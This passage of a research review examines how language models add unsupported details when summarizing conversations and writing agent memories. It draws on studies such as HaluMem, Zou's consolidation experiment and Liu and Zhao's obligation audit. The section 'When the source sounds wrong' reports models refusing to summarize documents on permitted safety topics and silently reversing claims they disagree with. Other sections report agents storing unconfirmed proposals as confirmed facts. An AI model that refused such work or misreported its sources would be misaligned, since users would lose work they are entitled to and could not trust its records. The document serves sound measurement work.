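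Barman and colleagues compare this with a human rate of about 55%, but that figure is for *recalling* lures, and people accept far more lures when they are shown them. The close match is therefore partly a coincidence, and a different threshold would have changed the number. The underlying finding is sound, because a lure does lie near the words that suggest it.

An embedding search that wrongly matches "sleep" with "bed" doesn't by itself add "sleep" to the memory store. In Mem0, a language model reads the words before it changes anything. The risk is greater in software that assumes a memory is already stored whenever the search finds a close match, because that software never compares the wording.

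### False pairs in a crowded context

If having the exact text protects a model, it should also keep the model from mixing up facts in that text. Cao and colleagues tested this with the fan effect. People who learn that a lawyer is in the park, the church and the bank find it harder to judge any one statement about the lawyer than people who learned only one of these facts.

In a first version with 32 pairs of people and places, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 99.1% when each item had one partner to 91.5% when each had two. The larger version used invented names for objects and locations, so the model couldn't rely on what it had learned in training. Items had 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 or 20 partners. The model read 980 pairs and answered 1,960 questions. Half the questions were about false pairs, which joined an object and a location from different studied pairs. Cao and colleagues repeated this five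 times with new names.

They recorded how strongly the model leaned towards each answer as well as which one it chose. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so for each question they calculated

score = log [P(old) / P(new)]

A score of zero means that the model assigns both answers the same probability, and a positive score means that "old" is more likely. With natural logarithms, a score of −4.7 means that "old" has a probability of about 0.9%, and a score of 6.6 means odds of roughly 700 to 1 in favour of "old".

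| | Items with 1 partner | Items with 20 partners |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| False pairs accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Mean score, studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Mean score, false pairs | −4.7 | about 0 |

The scores of false pairs varied widely, so the model accepted 16.9% of them even where their mean score was −4.7. As the number of partners grew, these scores rose and spread out further, and more of them crossed zero. The model remembered the true pairs throughout, but it became worse at recognizing that a combination of familiar parts was new.

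As an explanation of the error, global matching fits that pattern better than ACT-R, a well-known computer model of human thought. In ACT-R, each item has a limited amount of activation to share among its partners. The link from an item to any one fact weakens by the logarithm of the number of partners, or about 3.0 for 20 partners, so *true* pairs should become harder to recognize, but their scores went up. Global matching is a family of theories in which a question feels familiar to the extent that its parts resemble everything studied. An object and a location that have each appeared 20 times then seem familiar together, even if they never appeared together.

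People also accept more false pairs as the number of partners grows. In data from Reder and Ross (1983) that Cao and colleagues reproduce, the rate rose from 9% with one partner to 22% with four.

The results for 20 partners need some caution. Twenty objects and twenty locations can form only 400 pairs, and the model studied 400 pairs at that level, so some pairs must have included items from other levels. But the rise began at three partners, so it doesn't depend on the 20-partner results.

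The length of the test had an even larger effect. All the questions stayed in one growing context, and GPT-4.1 accepted 12.7% of the false pairs in the first 280 questions and 64.9% in the last 280. Each question added names and pairings to the context, including false ones. An agent that keeps discussing which client is in which city adds to its context in a similar way, even if it never reaches an answer.

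The explanation in *The Price of Meaning* is incomplete, because GPT-4.1 was still accepting most of the false pairs by the end even though the exact record was available throughout. This error is closer to the confusion that James and Hillinger suspected behind the merged sentences, and to the unsupported guess that a user is flying to Berlin to meet a client. It isn't schema-based false memory, since an invented object has no usual location. Newer models may have less trouble with it. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly in Zou's test with people and places, but that test was much easier, and the model made too few errors to show any effect of the number of partners.

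### Answering from notes

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared models that could read the original material with models that had only their own notes, as happens after consolidation. With the material in context, every model correctly repeated strings of up to 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. The models then condensed the material into at most four notes and answered from those alone.

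The models' scores dropped closer to human levels, but they forgot differently from people. Once a model working from notes got one digit wrong, it also got the next one wrong 94% of the time, against 71% for people. A typical mistake was to answer 3 1 0 3 4 when the full string was 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1, leaving off the end rather than filling it in with something plausible. Random digits have no theme, though, so they offer little basis for filling the gap. Wang and colleagues also included a word-recognition test, but the models only had to say whether each word had appeared before, so the test can't separate errors that fit a theme from other errors.

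The limit also applied to the number of notes, not their length. A capable model could fit a lot of information into four notes, which may be why the limit didn't make Claude Opus 4.6's scores on factual questions more humanlike.

Zou's experiment comes closest to the missing test. Claude Opus 5.5 had ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night it rewrote its notes from the day's transcript, and the next morning it had only the notes. On day 11, Zou put the new word lists into ordinary conversation and tested the model that evening, then again after the nightly rewrite. The model accepted no lures in any of the 30 runs.

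Zou's explanation is that the agent can't read back a word it never wrote down. This holds when the note contains the list, but a note can also replace the list with its theme. If the note says only "a list of words about sleep", the model has no more reason to accept "bed" than "sleep", and it should answer that it can't tell whether either word was on the list. If it accepts both and rejects "chair", it has made the same error people make.

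Claude's notes probably weren't that brief. It recalled 93% to 100% of a separate ordered list, so much of the exact detail had survived. By the tenth night the memory could hold 117,000 tokens, and the size limit never removed a whole entry in any run. The instructions told the model to keep the gist and let exact wording go, but also to fill the available space with specifics. The result is encouraging for agents with large memories and clear notes, but it doesn't show what happens when detail is lost. To test that, Zou would have to shrink the space for each list until the words no longer fit and see whether lures begin to appear.

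Another part of the experiment did produce false memories. Before some of the nightly rewrites, Zou corrupted up to 40% of the messages in the transcript with either passages from *Moby-Dick* or plausible wrong details. Claude recognized that the *Moby-Dick* passages were out of place. In one run that Zou inspected, its memory held 112 notes marking corrupted content and no text from the novel. In a run with wrong details, its memory held one such note.

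Claude often used the wrong details even when the transcript also contained the right ones. Zou looked at questions for which some relevant messages had been altered and at least one was intact. Claude answered 40% of these correctly after the plausible changes, compared with 79% after the random text and 75% with an uncorrupted transcript. It seems to have judged each message by whether it sounded likely and made less use of conflicts between messages. These errors fail the absence test, because the false details were in the text that Claude read. Still, they suggest that Claude does little to check a claim that fits the conversation before storing it in memory.

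Zou's test also included 16 questions per history about things the user had never said, but the recall scores cover only the 84 questions that had answers. The unanswerable questions resemble an agent's work more than a word list does, because an assistant has to recognize when it has no information about a user.

A published sample of Claude's notes from an uncorrupted run contains an addition that a word list would miss. The note describes a user who promised to make a photo slideshow for a sister's wedding, and it ends with a guess: "The wedding may be what Noah missed school for." Zou told the model to connect new events with what was already in memory, but built each history from several users' conversations. Claude may therefore have linked events from two different people's lives.

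## What language models add when they summarize

An agent that condenses its history is summarizing. Researchers were comparing machine-written summaries with their sources four years before ChatGPT had a memory feature, and their studies are useful here because an annotator can check each sentence of a summary against the complete source text.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides the errors into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source, and an extrinsic one adds material that the source doesn't contain. One news article in the study reported that Zac Goldsmith would run for mayor of London, probably against Sadiq Khan. One model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic hallucination that wrongly combined a name and a title from the article. Another wrote "Nigel Goldsmith",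 which was extrinsic because the article mentioned no Nigel. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article count as neither kind.

Four early models each wrote one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Between 73% and 79% of the summaries contained a hallucination, usually an added detail, and more than 90% of the additions were false. The rate for the journalists' own summaries was 77%, because each was the article's introductory sentence, which often gave facts that the rest of the article didn't repeat. Training on about 200,000 such pairs in effect taught the models to add details, but without a reporter's knowledge of the story. The rates are long out of date, but the study still shows that a model can learn to add details from people who had good reasons for doing so.

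Maynez and colleagues accepted additions from background knowledge if they were true, such as the correct year of the election. This is harder to defend for an agent's memory, because an encyclopedia won't show whether a user has a son.

### What a conversation suggests

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) examined how GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a much smaller model, summarized short everyday conversations. In one conversation, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and asks her to pick up Johnny because he has to work late. Betsy can't, and she reminds him that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", though neither Greg nor Betsy had said he was.

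Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference, a plausible statement that the conversation hints at but gives no direct evidence for. They explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that cooperative speakers leave out what their listeners already know. Betsy, for example, doesn't need to be told who Johnny is. A conversation between people who know each other well therefore leaves many gaps, and a summary for an outsider reads better with the gaps filled.

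Two linguists marked every passage in the summaries that distorted the conversation or wasn't supported by it, and one of the researchers then sorted the errors by type. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained such passages. An earlier study found them in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's news summaries. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors by the two language models, but only 1% of the errors by BART, an older model trained specifically to summarize. More than half of the older models' errors were logical errors, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation, compared with 17% for the newer models. These are shares of all errors, so the share of circumstantial inferences rose partly because other mistakes declined. Circumstantial inferences are also harder to notice, because they are natural guesses that don't look wrong.

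A couple who take turns collecting a boy from kindergarten are usually his parents, so "their son" probably counts as a reasonable inference on the four-grade scale. Another guess has weaker support. Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron answers "Honey" and explains that there is no time to come home. The summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter, but "honey" could equally be addressed to a partner, as in Greg's message to Betsy. The 38% therefore includes both reasonable inferences and unsupported ones. Ferracane and colleagues accept that such inferences can be reasonable in casual conversation, but point out that the stakes change in a doctor's office, where a model might infer diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar.

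Some summaries attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Of the two language models' errors about who or what a statement referred to, 58% credited the statement to the wrong source, compared with 5% of BART's. An assistant that made this mistake might record its own suggestion as the user's wish. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, including remarks that nobody made, exaggerations, and questions rewritten as statements. If a user asked "Is Porto cheaper than Lisbon?", an assistant that made the last of these errors might record in its memory that the user believes it is.

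### Common points that only one document makes

An agent that merges episodes has to work out what several records have in common. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested how well language models do this with sets of two to ten news articles or conversations. The documents were artificial, each about 750 words long and generated from a list of points that served as an answer key. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote bullet points about a given subtopic. In a second version of the task, they had to include only points that appeared in more than one document.

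In the headline result, up to 45% of the bullets about news and up to 75% of those about conversations were labeled hallucinated, but the label is misleading. A judge model compared each bullet with the answer key, not with the documents, and counted it as hallucinated if it matched nothing in the key. That count included accurate remarks on the wrong subtopic, vague opening lines, and some correct bullets that merged two points from the key. Merging points is what a consolidating agent is supposed to do. For conversations, counting partial matches as correct changed the result by about 30%.

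Belem and colleagues found milder problems when they read more than 700 bullets against the source documents, which were in sets of two. In the news sets, outright fabrications made up 0% to 9% of each model's errors. Subtle misrepresentations, such as presenting one person's opinion as a general claim, made up 9% to 37%. Most of the other errors were off-topic, repetitive or empty.

In the task that asked for common points, however, 59% to 67% of the errors were points that only one document made. Including such a point in a news digest is a failure to follow instructions, but a memory may need more than one source to support it, as the preference for DD/MM/YYYY depended on repeated corrections. An agent that treats a single remark as a recurring pattern has overstated its evidence, even if an inspector can trace every word to a real conversation.

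Merging statements also creates connections between them. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) lists false links of cause and time as a separate type of error, because both halves of a sentence can be accurate even when the "because" or "after" joining them is wrong. The claim that the user flies to Berlin "to meet a client" would be an example.

Belem and colleagues also gave the models 250 sets of documents, each with a related subtopic that none of the documents discussed, and told them to answer "No insights found" if they found nothing relevant. Llama 3.1 70B gave that answer in 71% of the news cases, the best result. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave it in only 21% of the conversation cases, and GPT-4o wrongly produced a summary up to 44% of the time. The models declined less often as the number of documents grew. A wrong answer could consist of true statements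 about a neighbouring subtopic, but an agent that made this mistake would still file them under a heading that its record doesn't support.

These models were from 2024, and newer ones may well decline more often. The request can still lead to the error, as when *Generative Agents* asks for a fixed number of insights. A nightly consolidation run likewise looks for patterns even if the day contained none. Later bullets in the 2024 models' lists tended to be less accurate, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash often ended with a "takeaway". Cutting every list to five bullets worked better than three other simple fixes, but it raised a combined score for accuracy and coverage by at most 2.5 percentage points.

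### From one study to everyone

A summary can also go wrong by dropping the limits of a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a text as generalized if its account of the results contained at least one of three things:

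1. A generic claim, which describes a whole category without a word such as "many" or "75%". "Parental warmth is protective" is an example.
2. A result in the present tense. One abstract reported that coffee "did not" cause significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and the summary wrote that it "does not".
3. A recommendation. One article described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet, and the summary concluded that the diet "should be considered".

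Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalized by this standard. When asked simply for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B produced 89 generalized summaries, an increase of 69. The widely quoted range of 26% to 73% is this net increase for the three worst models across three prompts. The table adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison.

| Net increase per 100 abstracts | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
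|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized summary across the models, and Claude was the only model given the request that didn't get worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. Another possibility is that the request produced longer summaries. One generic sentence is enough to mark a whole summary as generalized, so extra sentences alone would raise the count. Developers can't assume that "be accurate" in a memory prompt will keep claims narrow. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, worked better. The odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7.

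Human experts did much better than the models on the full articles. *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had published a summary of each article, and these summaries were not significantly more generalized than the articles. The models' odds of generalizing were 4.85 times those of the human writers. Odds are not percentages, so if people had generalized 40% of the articles, the models would have generalized 76%. The digest's contributors are specialists writing for other specialists, so a university press office might have done worse.

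Peters and Chin-Yee counted small and large changes alike. They coded one DeepSeek summary as generalized because it said weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract had "was associated", a change few readers would object to. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B deserves the label more. The study had found that a diabetes drug, given weekly at either of two doses, beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. The summary called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a summary was broader than its source, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim.

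By the same coding, nearly every useful memory would be a failure. An agent might turn "The user changed the date on three invoices" into "The user prefers DD/MM/YYYY", which is in the present tense and covers cases that haven't happened yet. Broadening is an error in a summary but the purpose of a derived memory, so the 26% to 73% range doesn't estimate how many memories lack support. The direction of the errors is more informative. The six newest models broadened a particular abstract's conclusion in 8% to 73% of cases and narrowed one in 0% to 7%. An agent that merges many such statements can't count on the mistakes to cancel out.

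The models may overrate broad claims. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models gave generic scientific statements higher ratings than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting research, while the human respondents clearly disfavoured them.

### When the source sounds wrong

If general knowledge pulls summaries towards what is usual, a model should report an expected claim more faithfully than a surprising one. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of short documents written in the style of institutional reports. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with the models' beliefs in one and contradicted them in the other. The false claims ranged from health misinformation to wrong mathematics. The models' only task was to summarize what each document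 said, true or not.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported 66.7% of the claims it disagreed with, 32.3 percentage points less than for the claims it agreed with. Every model trained to be helpful and harmless had a gap of at least 3.8 points. On historical, political and unsettled scientific questions, where the models had no confident belief, at least 86.6% of the summaries were faithful. So the errors depended on how firmly the model already believed something, as a schema account would predict.

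The models failed in different ways. On claims about safety and social bias, Claude refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silently reversed it in 46.9% at one stage of its training. Someone may notice a missing summary when an agent refuses, but a silent reversal gives the agent a false memory. Asking the models to reason first tended to widen the gap in the larger ones, from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

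Expectation explains only part of the effect. Tulu reversed 6.2% of the claims on safety topics before it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so much of the effect came from training that discourages harmful statements. Zahraei and colleagues also distinguish the effect from invention, because the model suppresses something in the source. The result can still look like human memory. If a user writes dates in the rare order of year, day and month, a model could "correct" them to the familiar YYYY-MM-DD in its notes, much as Bartlett's readers turned canoes into boats.

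### How often recent models go wrong

The broadest recent measurement comes from *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 28 models each summarized 1,800 conversations from six settings, with only the instruction "Summarize the above conversation". A separate model split the 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million single facts and checked each one against the conversation. The table gives the percentage of facts that the conversation supported.

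| Model | Everyday chats | Customer service | Meetings | All six settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.1% | 95.8% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 96.1% | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 95.6% | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, the lowest overall | 88.7% | 93.1% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

The everyday chats produced the most unsupported facts, even though they averaged about 215 tokens and the meetings about 10,000, so length was not the main problem. The likely reason is that friends and couples leave more unsaid than a committee does, as Grice's observation suggests. The chats come from the same two collections that Ferracane and colleagues used, and a personal assistant handles a good deal of this kind of talk.

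Newer models were little better at avoiding unsupported statements. GPT-5 included 82% of the facts that mattered, compared with 60% for GPT-4o, but about the same share of its statements were supported. Reasoning before answering didn't raise that share either, and for one large Qwen model it lowered the share from 95.3% to 93.9%. These figures are for 2025 models, and laboratories have since released stronger models than any in the comparison.

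The summaries averaged about 22 facts, and 96.4% of facts were supported. If errors were independent, a summary of that length would contain at least one unsupported fact 55% of the time (1 − 0.964²²). The true figure is probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster in difficult conversations. Performance still looks much worse when measured by summary than by fact, but the rate per fact better describes a memory store that saves each fact separately.

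Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, measures the percentage of a model's summaries that contain errors. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles to summarize and instructs it not to infer anything or use its own knowledge. In results published when Gemini 3 Pro was new, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest error rate, at 3.3%. The rate was above 10% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

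Longer articles led to more errors in this test, but they also allowed longer summaries, with more chances for error, because a summary could be up to a fifth as long as its article. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the one for meetings. How errors are counted may also help explain why the two tests rank models differently. Zhou and colleagues found slightly better support for GPT-5's statements than for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's (96.4% against 95.6%). But Flash Lite included only 57% of the important facts, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to make errors.

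Software judged the summaries in both tests, which limits how much a small difference can mean. Vectara's own paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), reports that trained detectors and language-model judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a review of the field, reports that language-model judges favour text resembling their own. The judge in the conversation study, DeepSeek-V3.2, was a later version of two of the models it assessed, although the rankings stayed similar with judges from two other companies.

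Zhou and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 2,625 facts. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported facts it accepts and the share of unsupported facts it rejects, was 87%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. The judge rejected only 3.6% of GPT-5's facts, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the supported ones. If its balanced accuracy on GPT-5's facts was also 87%, it caught only about three-quarters of the unsupported ones, and the true share of unsupported facts could be as high as 4.9%. The true share could also be below 3.6% if some of the rejections were mistakes.

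Models also add unsupported claims when they summarize specialized material. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) examined 1,800 summaries of clinical trials that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the most prominent of six kinds of failure for all three models. Letting the models consult a database of medical knowledge raised an automatic faithfulness score by just 0.013.

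### Guesses, slips and missing details

Only some of these additions resemble human false recall. "Their son", "daughter" and the diagnosis inferred from blood sugar fit a schema, because they draw on knowledge of how families and illnesses usually are. Crediting a remark to the wrong speaker is more like a slip, unless the model tends to reassign remarks to the most likely speaker. The closing "takeaway" and the generic claim instead follow a pattern in how people write summaries. A point wrongly listed as common to several documents fits the request, which implied that there were common points.

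None of the conversation studies ran the comparison the excess test requires. An experimenter could give models many conversations like Greg and Betsy's and count how often the summaries call the child a son, a nephew or a neighbour's boy. If the choice followed the usual make-up of families and changed with the setting, knowledge of the world would be the best explanation. The paired documents of Zahraei and colleagues come closest to this design, but they test what happens to claims already in the text, not which missing claims a model adds.

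The loss-of-detail test is harder to meet. In all of these studies the model could read the source as it wrote, so faded traces can't explain the errors. The activation and monitoring account fits them better. An agent that still has the transcript can correct "their son" if someone asks.

Once the summary replaces the transcript, nothing marks "their son" as a guess. Memory prompts can also allow more inference than summarization prompts. Vectara's summarization prompt forbids inference, while Google Cloud's memory service prompts for implied preferences by default, so error rates measured on summarization may underestimate errors in memory systems. The number of unsupported statements in real memory stores has to be measured separately.

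Omissions may do more harm than additions because they are far more common. GPT-4o left out about 40% of the important facts across all the conversations that Zhou and colleagues tested, and 63% of those in meetings. GPT-5 left out 18% overall and 19% in meetings. Without the transcript, a model must either admit that it doesn't know or guess from what is typical. Suppose Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect their son, and the conversation shows that Greg normally does it on Tuesdays. If the agent's note records only the argument, a model later asked who normally picks the boy up on Tuesdays may guess that it is his mother.

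## How many written memories the conversation does not support

Between late 2025 and autumn 2026, several groups counted the unsupported statements in agents' memory stores by comparing what each agent wrote with what it had read. Their main figures range from about 9% to about 40% of memories. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each group counted as an error and how much of the history its judge could see.

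### Two scores from one benchmark

In *HaluMem* (2026, first version November 2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues ran five memory systems on the same conversations and scored every memory the systems stored. They invented lives for 20 users, with careers, illnesses, friendships and changing tastes, and turned those lives into conversations with an assistant. In the medium version, each user's conversations run to about 160,000 tokens. A reference list contains the 14,948 memories a system should have stored. Human annotators checked more than half of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

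GPT-4o compared each stored memory with the conversation and the reference list. It gave a memory full credit if the two sources together supported everything in it, half credit if they supported only part of it, and no credit if they supported none of it. Accuracy is the average credit, so Mem0's 60.9% means that between 39% and 78% of its memories contained something unsupported. The share is 39% if all the flawed memories were wholly unsupported and 78% if all of them were partly supported.

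Chen and colleagues also report a much higher score, between 86% and 92%, for "target" memories that match the reference list. Under their scoring prompt, a memory matches if every piece of information in it belongs to a field that the list also contains, such as residence or food preference, even if the value is wrong. In one of their examples, a user who once disliked parrots has become fascinated by them, and the system stores "Dislikes parrots". That memory counts as a match because the list has an entry about the user's feelings towards parrots.

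Mem0's remaining memories scored about 14%, a figure calculated from the published counts. Mem0 wrote 16,291 memories and received about 9,915 credits. Its 10,556 target memories received about 9,106 of those credits, leaving about 809 for the other 5,735.

| System | Memories written | Score, all | Score, target memories | Score, the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 16,291 | 60.9% | 86.3% | 14% |
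| Mem0 with a graph | 16,230 | 61.9% | 87.2% | 15% |
| Memobase | 17,081 | 32.3% | 92.2% | 4% |
| MemOS | 71,793 | 59.6% | 86.3% | 14% |
| Supermemory | 22,551 | 60.8% | 90.3% | 11% |

The smallest credit a memory can earn is a half, so an average of 15% means that at most 30% of those memories earned any credit. It seems unlikely that the systems invented most of what they wrote on subjects outside the list, as this average implies, because even the weakest model in Zhou and colleagues' study of conversation summaries got nine in ten facts right.

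The scoring method could also explain the results. The judge saw only one dialogue and its reference memories, and the prompt instructed it to treat anything absent from both as unsupported. A memory that correctly added a detail from an earlier session would therefore lose credit. The judge may also have relied more on the short list of reference memories than on the long conversation, and marked down true statements missing from that list.

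The long version of the test makes the second explanation more likely. Chen and colleagues lengthened the conversations by inserting questions and answers about general knowledge and mathematics. Supermemory then wrote 77,134 memories instead of 22,551, and its score for memories outside the list fell to about 4%. Yet if a user asked about a theorem, the conversation should easily support a memory that says so.

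This group probably also includes real inventions, because an invented detail often adds its own field. Suppose the list says that a user has supportive friends and hopes to open a school. A memory that the friends are helping with the school adds a new kind of information, so it falls outside the target group. The higher score therefore leaves out many of the additions that most resemble false recall, while the lower score may mix them with good memories. Nobody can tell the proportion without reading the memories.

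Later papers use the benchmark in ways that can hide the difference. *NLPG* (2026) lists 92.24% for Memobase under "Memory Accuracy", the name that Chen and colleagues give to the 32.29% score. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026) points out that a language model judges all of the benchmark's measures, and prefers another test partly for that reason. Newer systems also score far better than those from 2025. In *MemReader* (2026), a model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 95.66% extraction accuracy on the medium version. Some of that gain could come from learning what sort of statement a reference list contains.

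Several of the benchmark's authors work for MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS. MemOS had the highest recall, at 74% of the reference memories, but it also wrote nearly five memories for every reference memory. The combined extraction score uses recall and the target score, so it doesn't penalise bad memories outside the reference list, which favours systems that write many memories. However, Chen and colleagues also published a result on which MemOS came last.

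### When the assistant supplies the false detail

That result comes from 2,648 distractors, which are false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In a related example, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks the assistant and mentions Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark.

MemOS ignored 45% of the distractors in the medium version, Supermemory 52%, Mem0 57% and Memobase 81%. A system can score well on this measure by writing very few memories. In the long version, Mem0 ignored 88% of the distractors but also missed 97% of what it should have stored.

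A stored distractor fails the absence test because the detail was in the text the system read. The system wrongly attributes the assistant's words to the user, an error similar to the misattributed remarks in the summaries that Ferracane and colleagues examined. Such errors provide little evidence about whether models invent details from general knowledge.

It can still do harm, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, found with proposals. In one of their scenarios, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches, and the user moves on without answering. Weeks later another pitch arrives, and the agent has to decide whether it may decline. The researchers gave such histories to two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each running on two different models. When the agents stored an unanswered proposal, they recorded it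 as confirmed information or a fact about the user between 86% and 100% of the time.

These percentages leave out proposals that the agents never stored, so they don't show how often a user's silence leads to a false memory. There are many chances for this to happen, though. In a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Chen, Chen and colleagues found that users didn't take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals at all. Storing the full conversation wouldn't solve the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues also used pairs of accepted and ignored proposals to test whether a model would act on the accepted one and ask first about the ignored one. With the whole history in view, the best of four small models made both decisions correctly in only 14% of pairs.

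### A memory as a list of obligations

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined whether a memory's full meaning follows from the history before it. They used 400 unedited model-written memories, half from the LoCoMo conversations and half from the medium version of HaluMem.

They split each memory into obligations, which are the claims, relations and qualifications that must all hold for the memory to be supported. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence that the user moved, that there was a new job, and that the job caused the move. If *s* is 1 for an obligation that the history supports and 0 for any other, then

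support for the memory = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

Because the scores are multiplied, a single zero makes the result zero. A memory with four sound claims and one invented cause therefore fails outright, which is stricter than giving it half credit.

For each claim, two separate runs of a language model judged whether the claim was clear enough to be true or false, whether any of the passages, alone or together, established it, and whether any established its opposite. The last two questions are separate so that missing evidence doesn't count as evidence against a claim. A message that reports a later change, such as a user leaving in July a job they took in May, counts as an update to the earlier record rather than a contradiction. A third run settled disagreements using answers that weren't labeled by run. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the final labels 96% of the time.

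One of the memories concerns Sharon Brown, an invented user. The history says that she aspires to establish a sports academy. Separately, it describes her social network as supportive. According to the memory, she is actively building the academy and her network supports that effort. The memory can be divided like this:

| Obligation | What the history contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharon has a sports academy in mind | She aspires to establish one | Supported |
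| She is building it now | Only the aspiration | Unsupported |
| Her social network is supportive | A general description of it as supportive | Supported |
| The network supports the academy | Nothing that connects the two | Unsupported |

Someone searching the history for "academy" and "supportive" would find both and might well approve the memory. The errors are in a verb's tense and in the link between two true statements. An assistant that relied on this memory might ask Sharon how construction is going or suggest that she ask her friends for money they never offered.

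### Missing citations and missing support

Each memory came with citations to the passages that the writing model had used. Liu and Zhao first judged each memory by its citations alone, and found them insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0% of the others. A memory with insufficient citations is not necessarily made up, because other parts of the conversation may support it.

They then added up to 12 passages that a keyword search found in earlier conversation, up to a total of 16. They excluded later conversation, because a memory can't draw on something that hadn't happened yet. They also didn't count older memories as independent evidence, since a false memory could then have been used to support a copy of itself. The judges couldn't tell which passages came from the citations and which from the search.

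The wider conversation history supported about 60% of the memories with insufficient citations (51 of 85 in LoCoMo and 61 of 102 in the other set). Most of the memories that seemed invented therefore came from an earlier session that the model didn't cite. Of the 201 memories that their citations did support, 39 needed several passages together, so a check for a single matching sentence would have rejected them.

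After the wider search, 17% to 21% of the memories in each set remained unsupported. Liu and Zhao reached a settled verdict on 391 of the 400, and 78 of these, or 20%, failed. (Models that screened the same memories before storage let most of the 78 through.)

A keyword search can miss a relevant passage, so some of the 78 may have had support that nobody found. Reading more of the history can also show that a memory is wrong. In one conversation, a character named Tim says he is learning the violin. Elsewhere, someone asks how long he has been playing the piano again, and he answers "about four months". The memory records that he has been learning the violin for about four months. Its citations seemed to support this, and only the wider history revealed the error.

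The 20% is closer to the error rates of summaries than it looks, because one memory usually makes several claims. In the part of the audit for which Liu and Zhao give a full count, 160 memories contained 643 obligations, or about four each. If errors were independent, a memory with four facts would have a 14% chance of containing at least one unsupported fact at the overall error rate that Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-5's summaries, and a 25% chance at its rate for everyday chats. The comparison is rough, because an obligation isn't quite a fact and open models much smaller than GPT-5 wrote the memories. But similar error rates per fact could explain both results.

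### Why the two studies disagree

Liu and Zhao's results look better than HaluMem's, even though the all-or-nothing rule should have made them look worse. The evidence available to the judge probably explains much of the difference. Half of Liu and Zhao's memories come from the conversations that Chen, Niu and colleagues wrote. The share of those memories judged to be supported was 47% when the judge had only the citations, and 77% for the same memories when it had the wider history.

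The systems differed too. MemOS wrote almost 72,000 memories, which must include many trivial ones, while Liu and Zhao sampled memories from two other writing procedures and gave each conversation equal weight. Only Liu and Zhao had every memory judged twice, independently. For an agent that writes short memories of several claims each, one in five is the better estimate of the share that include claims the history does not support. But that estimate comes from research systems on artificial conversations, and the most widely used product seems to do better.

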